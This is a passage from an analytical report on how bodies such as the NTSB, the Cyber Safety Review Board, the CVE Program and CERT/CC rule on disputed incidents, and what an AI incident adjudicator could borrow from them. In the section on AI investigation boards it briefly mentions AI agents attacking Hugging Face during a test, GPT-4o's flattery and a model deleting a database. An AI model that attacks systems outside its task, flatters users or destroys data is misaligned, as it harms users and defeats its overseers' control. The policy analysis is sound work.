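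A crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 tested this arrangement. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla was a party to the investigation but published blog posts during the investigation that pointed to the driver's inattention. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. In February 2020 the Board found that Autopilot had steered the car into the area beside the barrier because of the system's limitations. It also found that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. It listed Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor.

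This is a much better answer than "user error, not AI error" because the Board identified both the machine's mistake and the human's, and explained how each made the other more dangerous. It could do this partly because nobody would have to pay as a result. Federal law bars the use of any part of the Board's accident report in civil suits for damages, though lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports. Huang's family sued Tesla and settled in 2024, so no jury decided who was liable.

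A weakness of the party system, which RAND researchers pointed out in 1999, is that the companies helping to investigate are often the ones victims will sue. These companies see the evidence early and can argue for their own theory, while the families are excluded. In a dispute about AI, this system would include the developer and exclude the injured user, who may be the only person who knows what she typed and why. An AI version should at least let her give evidence and comment on the facts before anyone votes.

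Parties to an investigation and others with a direct interest can ask the NTSB to reconsider its findings. They need new evidence or an argument that the findings are wrong, and the Board won't revisit arguments it has already considered. It will consider petitions filed long after the event. In 2014 it rejected one about TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996.

Someone who disputes an NTSB finding can petition the Board but cannot appeal its decision in court. After a small plane crashed in Indiana in 2006 and killed five students, the NTSB blamed errors by the pilot, Georgina Joshi. Her father commissioned his own investigation and petitioned for a different finding. The Board refused, and in 2015 a federal appeal court held that it could not review the decision because the Board's reports have no legal consequences. The court's reasoning is logical, but it was little comfort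 to a father whose daughter the Board had blamed for four other deaths. He had less recourse than Ergobaby, which got a court to block an unverified complaint.

### A cyber board without a subpoena

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021. Its part-time members came from government agencies and private companies. It could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security, which housed it, asked Congress in 2023 for limited subpoena power, but the board never got it.

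Even so, the board settled part of a dispute that outsiders could not have settled. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. That September Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a file that recorded a computer's memory after a crash. The board asked for the evidence, and in November Microsoft admitted to the board that its account was inaccurate, because it had found no such file containing the key. Microsoft did not correct the public version until March 2024. In its report that April, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It could not say how the hackers had got the key, because Microsoft still didn't know.

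Microsoft cooperated, which made the review possible. It had good reasons to, since the US government is a major customer and US officials were among the victims. A small AI developer with no government contracts might have declined.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had difficulty avoiding conflicts of interest in its Microsoft review because the people who understood cloud security tended to work for Microsoft's rivals. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a Google executive and stepped aside for the review. Dmitri Alperovitch, who had co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and since left it, replaced her as acting deputy chair. The choice shows how few qualified outsiders there were, and a board on frontier AI would have even fewer to choose from.

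The Cyber Safety Review Board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation against American telephone companies, when the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. The review ended without a report. Later that year, Democratic senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to re-establish the board.

| Body | What it decides about a disputed report | How it gets evidence | What a company can do if it disagrees |
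|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC database | Whether the report is accurate enough to publish | From the reporter and the manufacturer | Comment, claim an inaccuracy, or sue |
| NHTSA crash reports | Nothing about cause when the report arrives | Companies have to report | Contest any later finding of a defect |
| NTSB | The probable cause | From parties, and by subpoena | Propose its own findings, then petition for reconsideration |
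| Cyber Safety Review Board | What happened and what should change | Voluntary cooperation | Refuse to take part, or publish its own account |

### Which features would work for AI

Wei and Heim looked at nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They studied how reports come in more than how anyone rules on them, so their cases are better evidence of what information an adjudicator would have than of whether its decisions would be right.

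Pilots and others report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the most admired system in one study. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

The Federal Railroad Administration set up a close copy of the aviation reporting system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. A neutral host and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to take part. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would be hard to persuade too, since they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes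 depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

Taking reports from several kinds of people should transfer well to AI disputes. In a study of aircraft that hit birds and other wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7 per cent that had also come from other sources. The overlap is more relevant to AI disputes, because if the company that runs a chatbot and the company that built the model both report the same failure, an adjudicator can compare their accounts before either knows what the other has said.

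Most consumer complaints will not reach a regulator unless companies pass them on. In a European Commission poll, 81 per cent of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had gone to the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer and 10 per cent to a government agency.

Exact definitions matter because companies use gaps in them to avoid reporting. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole. An AI law that exempted incidents due to "user error" would encourage companies to withhold reports in the same way.

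Legal protection for reports is the hardest feature to copy. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. But an injured patient may need that report to prove her case. The NTSB protects its investigators' conclusions but lets both sides use the facts, which seems the best compromise available.

### Proposals for an AI investigation board

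Several people have proposed an NTSB for AI. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued since 2017 for a National Algorithms Safety Board, and CSET has proposed an investigation agency with much the same role. Wei and Heim, who do not call for a board, think companies cooperate with the NTSB because it doesn't regulate them, lets them take part in investigations and gives them access to information about the accident.

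Such a board would suit a case like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR read the agents' transcripts but had no legal right to them. A board could have insisted on seeing them and questioned the staff who designed the test.

One objection to an AI investigation board is that AI, unlike aviation, is not a single industry. The same model may write legal briefs, guide a surgeon and delete a database, and no single staff could understand all three. Agencies that know a field already investigate AI within it, as the NTSB did in Mountain View. This objection is strong against a board that handles everything, but weaker against a small one whose investigators know how to read model transcripts and are lent to other agencies. Another body would also add to the burden on American companies, which already face at least 45 federal requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, from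 22 agencies.

Others doubt that investigators would know how to interpret the evidence. An aircraft investigator can find a cracked part and test one like it, but Wei and Heim describe AI incident investigation as immature, with no agreed methods. OpenAI could not fully explain GPT-4o's flattery even with all its own records. A board might often have to report that it could not determine why a model behaved as it did. It could still establish what the model did, what permissions it had and which warnings people ignored, and those are often the easiest things to fix.

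Delay is a more serious problem. The NTSB took almost two years to complete its Mountain View investigation. An AI developer may have replaced the model several times by then, and a finding about a retired model doesn't help users of the new one. A board would need to publish the facts within weeks and determine the probable cause later. The NTSB already does something similar, usually publishing a preliminary report about a month after an accident.

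Politicians may also interfere. The Cyber Safety Review Board existed only by executive order, which made it easy to remove all its members. A statute does not fully prevent this. The NTSB is established by statute and its members serve fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

A board can also avoid difficult cases even if nobody dismisses it. Biden ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies broke into several federal agencies. The board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a free logging program, and never produced a report on SolarWinds. A law creating an AI board should therefore list the incidents the board must investigate, such as any death in which an AI agent acted without human approval, and require it to explain publicly why it declines a case.

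## Funding, independence and legal exposure of the adjudicator

A government can stop an adjudicator by dismissing its members, as the Trump administration did with the Cyber Safety Review Board, or by letting a contract expire, as nearly happened to the CVE Program in April 2025. An adjudicator's funder may also influence who hears about its cases first. A company that dislikes a finding can sue the people who published it.

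### The contract behind the CVE list

On 15 April 2025 MITRE, which runs much of the CVE Program, said the US government contract paying for this work would expire the next day. It planned to keep the website up but add no new records (KrebsOnSecurity, *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). CISA extended the contract late that night (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension lasted 11 months (The Record, *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*).

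There is no sign that anyone in Washington wanted to influence a ruling. But MITRE hears appeals and issues numbers when no other organization will, so a reporter with an open dispute would probably have had nobody to decide it.

The US government pays for the centre of the CVE Program but for little of the rest. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reports that US taxpayers funded about 2,264 of the nearly 23,500 new records over six months of 2025, or 9.6 per cent. About 300 other organisations also contributed records, and they would have had nowhere to publish them without the centre.

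CVE Board members have tried repeatedly to learn what the contract says. One filed a freedom-of-information request about MITRE's work and pay, but the government denied it for lack of detail. According to the Board's September 2025 minutes, a CISA representative said government staff may not advise people on how to write a successful request. MITRE's staff turned down requests for the contract at both Board meetings in January 2026. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the contract sets targets for closing disputes or lets CISA intervene in them. Nothing suggests that it does either, but publishing the terms would easily settle the question.

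After the scare, some Board members set up the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that would run the program with CISA as one of several contributors. CISA replied that private bodies have conflicts of interest and put "shareholder value over national security". The foundation has no shareholders, so this is a weak argument against it. CISA's argument that software companies have reasons to play down their own vulnerabilities is stronger, because employees of Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom sit on the Board. But the US government has a conflict too, because its intelligence agencies sometimes keep vulnerabilities secret so they can use them.

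The CVE program's funding looks safer now. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a Board member who co-founded the foundation, said that the program used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget but is now funded before that money is divided up. The contract's terms are still secret, and one person close to the program called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". The 24-member Board is mostly advisory, and MITRE has the final say over operations.

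Congress may make the arrangement more permanent. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the program from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). That concern is reasonable for detailed procedures, which the program revises often, but a law could guarantee the funding without addressing how a vulnerability is defined.

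In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that CISA could already measure many of the plan's proposed signs of success but doesn't publish the figures (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, cites a forecast of 96,000 records for 2026, about twice the 2025 total. CISA's head of vulnerability response, Lindsey Cerkovnik, was about to leave after nearly six years, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*.

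Others have prepared for the next crisis. CSO Online reported that VulnCheck had reserved blocks of CVE numbers and that the EU's cybersecurity agency had launched its own system of identifiers. A spare catalogue gives good protection against a funding failure, but the operators of two catalogues could reach opposite decisions about the same claim, and a supplier that lost in one would cite the other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes that other countries share the cost and governance of a single catalogue. That would make it much harder for one government to close the program by accident, but more governments would then expect a say in how it is run.

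### Paying to hear first

Critics of CERT/CC worried about what its funders received in return. In April 2001, CERT/CC and the Electronic Industries Alliance, a trade association, formed the Internet Security Alliance. Member companies would pay $2,500 to $70,000 a year, depending on revenue, and would generally hear about new threats 45 days before the public, according to ZDNet's *CERT group to sell cyber-threat warnings* (2001). US agencies, which were giving CERT/CC $3.5 million a year, already got early warnings, as InternetNews's *Groups* explained. Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions* pointed out that companies paid the alliance, not CERT/CC, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

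The distinction did not satisfy everyone who supplied the information. Around the start of 2003, Next Generation Security Software (NGSS), an 11-person firm that looked for vulnerabilities, stopped reporting to CERT/CC. InternetNews's *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* reports that a software vendor had heard from government departments about six flaws it was still fixing. NGSS's co-founder, Mark Litchfield, complained that CERT/CC was "profiting from our hard work" because the alliance paid to sponsor it. He asked CERT/CC to sign a promise not to share NGSS's reports with sponsors, and said it refused because the sponsors wouldn't allow such a promise.

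Jeff Carpenter, CERT/CC's manager, answered that the policy had been public for more than two years and that the centre was not trying to make money. He argued that people who run important systems need time to defend them before attackers learn of a weakness. That argument supports warning a power company early, but it hardly supports warning a retailer that pays membership dues before a hospital that doesn't.

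Selling early access also gives the seller a reason to prefer long delays, because members pay to know what others don't. CERT/CC had chosen its 45-day delay before the alliance existed, so there is no evidence that the fees lengthened it. But CERT/CC lost NGSS as a source because of the arrangement. NGSS, which had published 49 alerts in 2002 and had another 28 waiting, said it would now release its findings itself.

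An adjudicator for AI incidents would have even more reason not to sell advance notice of its rulings. Investors and rivals could profit from knowing that a panel was about to rule against a large developer, and the case file might contain private details such as a user's medical questions. If some people need an urgent warning, the adjudicator should decide whom to warn based on how exposed they are to the danger.

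### Huawei and the reach of American law

A government's export rules can also affect who belongs to FIRST, the worldwide association of response teams. FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019 on legal advice after the United States changed its export rules, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. That May, the US Commerce Department had put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on its Entity List, so American organisations needed a licence to send them certain technology. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2019), it was unclear whether the information FIRST's members share counted as a restricted export.

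FIRST did not accuse Huawei of anything, and its director, Chris Gibson, said that companies such as Huawei should be able to take part. Members share intelligence about threats, so TechNode (2019) warned that the suspension could put at risk Huawei's many users, who had no part in the company's dispute with Washington.

Other technical bodies faced the same problem. The IETF, where engineers write internet standards, stated in *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019) that it is based in the United States and must obey US law. The IEEE, a professional association for engineers, at first barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It dropped the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules, and replaced its 22 May statement on 2 June (IEEE, 2019). In June 2020 the department also let American companies share some technology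 with Huawei to write standards. A panel that rules on AI incidents could not count on that exception, because it does not write standards.

The United States added Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, to the same list in January 2025. If an American panel heard a claim against such a company, reading the company's logs would probably cause little trouble, but the panel might need a licence to send the company its technical analysis, and a developer can't answer evidence it can't see. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have also forbidden people to give details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

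Moving the panel to Switzerland would make it look more neutral, but US export rules can still apply to American technology abroad. Relying on published evidence wherever possible is more practical, since those rules generally exempt it. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so a panel in any country can test those models without the developer's help. Chinese and American investigators could each examine confidential logs in their own country and publish their findings in a common format, but people elsewhere would have good reason to doubt a finding that cleared a company from the investigators' own country.

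### When a company sues over a finding

A company can sue for defamation if someone publishes a false statement of fact that damages its reputation. Truth is a defence, and courts usually protect honest opinions based on facts the publisher has disclosed. Adding the word "allegedly" gives limited protection, because someone who repeats a false accusation can be as liable as the person who made it.

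Defamation law makes an exception for fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, so the AI Incident Database's preference for court filings has a legal advantage as well as an editorial one. In the United States, websites are generally not liable for material that other people supply, but this protection does not cover the titles and summaries that the database's editors write themselves.

Companies can also use contract and trade-secret law to try to block unfavorable findings. In February 2017 the security company CrowdStrike relied mainly on such claims when it asked an American court to stop NSS Labs, which tested security products, from publishing a critical test of CrowdStrike's software. The judge declined, and NSS Labs published. When the two settled in 2019, NSS Labs conceded that its results were inaccurate and that the product had not been properly configured. The judge was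 still right to allow publication, because a court that blocks every contested result would also block the correct ones.

Most of the cost of defending a libel suit comes before any judgment. Two editors with no legal department might remove a true entry to avoid a year of letters from lawyers. Some American states help small publishers greatly by letting judges dismiss weak suits over public speech quickly and make the losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. A federal agency is safer because nobody can sue the US government for libel damages, but a company can ask a court to stop an agency from publishing, as Ergobaby did.

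Conditional immunity would suit an expert panel better than blanket immunity. Under a 1986 US law, doctors who judge a colleague's competence are not liable for damages if they made a reasonable effort to find the facts and gave the colleague notice and a fair hearing. A similar law for AI panels would protect members from most lawsuits and give them a strong reason to hear the developer before ruling.

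### Records that end up in court

Courts can force companies to produce documents that no volunteer or panel could get. In a copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI later had to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. This power helps injured users who can afford to sue, but it also makes companies careful about what they write down.

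McGregor thinks legal exposure explains much of the silence about AI incidents. He started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, expecting companies and governments to build and share their own collections. In June 2026 he wrote that this had not happened as he had hoped. A company that records an incident is documenting a harm, which someone would need to show to claim damages. He cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction while about 2,000 similar suits were pending. Many companies do keep complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws, which serve some of the same purposes but are not called incident records.

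He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make products safer, but an adjudicator would see even less of what happened. Going through lawyers may not protect the company either. Legal privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and a related rule covers work done to prepare for a lawsuit, but neither covers the underlying facts. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a judge ordered it to give a security firm's investigation report to customers who were suing the bank. Capital One had hired the firm through its lawyers, but the judge found that the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons.

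McGregor gives a political explanation for what governments publish. Publishing security vulnerabilities benefits both companies and the public, whereas publishing a list of harms helps people sue powerful companies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission fought hard for its power to publish reports of harm, and no agency has done the same for software. He therefore advises governments to start with security incidents, label them clearly as such, and expand later.

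The history of computer security supports the first half of this advice. In 2001 Dave McCurdy, the head of the Electronic Industries Alliance, told senators that freedom-of-information rules deterred companies from sharing sensitive information with the government (Senate Commerce Committee, *Holes in the Net*, 2004). Congress exempted much of that information from those rules in 2002, and in 2015 it passed a law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of an attack. No comparable US law protects a company that reports bad medical advice from its chatbot. Congress let the 2015 law lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for a few months, and in January members of the CVE Board were exchanging news of another short extension.

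The promise to expand later is harder to believe. CERT/CC has existed since 1988 and the CVE list since 1999, and neither has expanded to serve people harmed by software when no attacker was involved. McGregor himself has argued, with Kathrin Grosse, that security methods fit other incidents badly. A government that follows his advice should set a date for accepting reports of other harms when it opens the programme, because a successful security office will have little reason to take on more controversial work.

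Researchers who bring claims also need protection. Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't clearly cover someone who asks a chatbot thousands of medical questions to measure its errors, and it doesn't stop a company from suing that person or closing their account. In 2024, Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith or close their accounts. An adjudicator could require that promise from any developer that wants to take part.

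### Three ways to pay

| Who pays | Conflict of interest | Endurance | Reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors, with volunteers doing much of the work | Few ties to the accused, but a few people's views count for a lot | Depends on those people staying | Anything public, in any country | Low |
| The AI industry | The accused companies and their rivals pay | Lasts while companies see a benefit | Companies that join, and records they agree to share | Moderate, and companies can easily afford it |
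| One government | Ministers may favour national companies or punish foreign ones | Depends on budgets and elections | Can demand records, but mostly at home | Varies widely |

The CVE contract is a poor guide to what rulings cost because it also pays for other work, including a catalogue of common types of software weakness. Handling all the claims of inaccuracy it receives should cost the Consumer Product Safety Commission only about $84,000 a year. Claims about AI would cost more to judge, since somebody would have to read transcripts and run tests. Even at $20,000 a case, 200 cases a year would cost $4 million, which is a small sum for a government or the large developers.

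### Protecting the people who decide

Companies can fund an adjudicator without knowing whether it will rule in their favour. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, which decides whether advertisements mislead the public, is funded by a levy of 0.1 per cent on most advertising spending. A separate organisation collects the money and does not tell the authority who paid. A levy of 0.01 per cent of revenue would raise $5 million a year from an AI developer with annual revenue of $50 billion. The British levy is voluntary, but a legal duty to pay would prevent an AI developer from withdrawing its money after losing an important case. Because AI has few large developers, one withdrawal could greatly reduce the adjudicator's funding.

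A large gift in advance also helps an adjudicator stay independent, but the money eventually runs out. In 2019 Facebook put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputes about what the company removes from its platforms. The company, by then called Meta, added $150 million in 2022. Meta could not take back the first sum after a ruling it disliked, but the board still needed the company's goodwill to get the second.

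In January 2026 the CVE Board received a complaint under its code of conduct and found that the code did not say what to do about members with conflicts of interest. It agreed to give the case to a small group of members without conflicts, and to keep anyone with a conflict out of both the review and the decision. Other parts of the program could help gather facts, but the group would decide. The members handled this well, but they were writing the recusal rule while a complaint was pending. An AI panel should have its rule ready before the first case and should count recent employment, shares, research grants and free access to models as possible conflicts.

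Including outsiders on a panel matters because even an honest engineer may share her industry's idea of what counts as a fault. Two-thirds of the Advertising Standards Authority's council members come from outside advertising. In the AI flaw trial at DEF CON in 2024, by contrast, the developer and its partners judged the reports. Suppliers also often rule first on CVE claims about their own products. A panel of five could have two people who have built models and three with no ties to any developer, one of whom has represented injured users.

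The Oversight Board publishes its reasons when it decides a full case, so readers can see which rule it applied and how Meta responded. MITRE's letter to curl, which mostly agreed with curl's argument, gave the losing party much less explanation. Publishing reasons also helps limit funders' influence, because a panel that treats a sponsor leniently has to explain why it ruled against a similar company the month before.

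An outside audit can catch favouritism that no single decision reveals. The US Government Accountability Office reported how many claims of inaccuracy the Consumer Product Safety Commission had accepted in its database's first months, and why. Nobody has published a comparable count of CVE appeals. An auditor of an AI panel could go further and take a random sample of closed cases, remove the names and outcomes, and ask new experts to decide them. If the experts disagreed with the panel far more often when it had ruled for a company that funds it, that would suggest favouritism.
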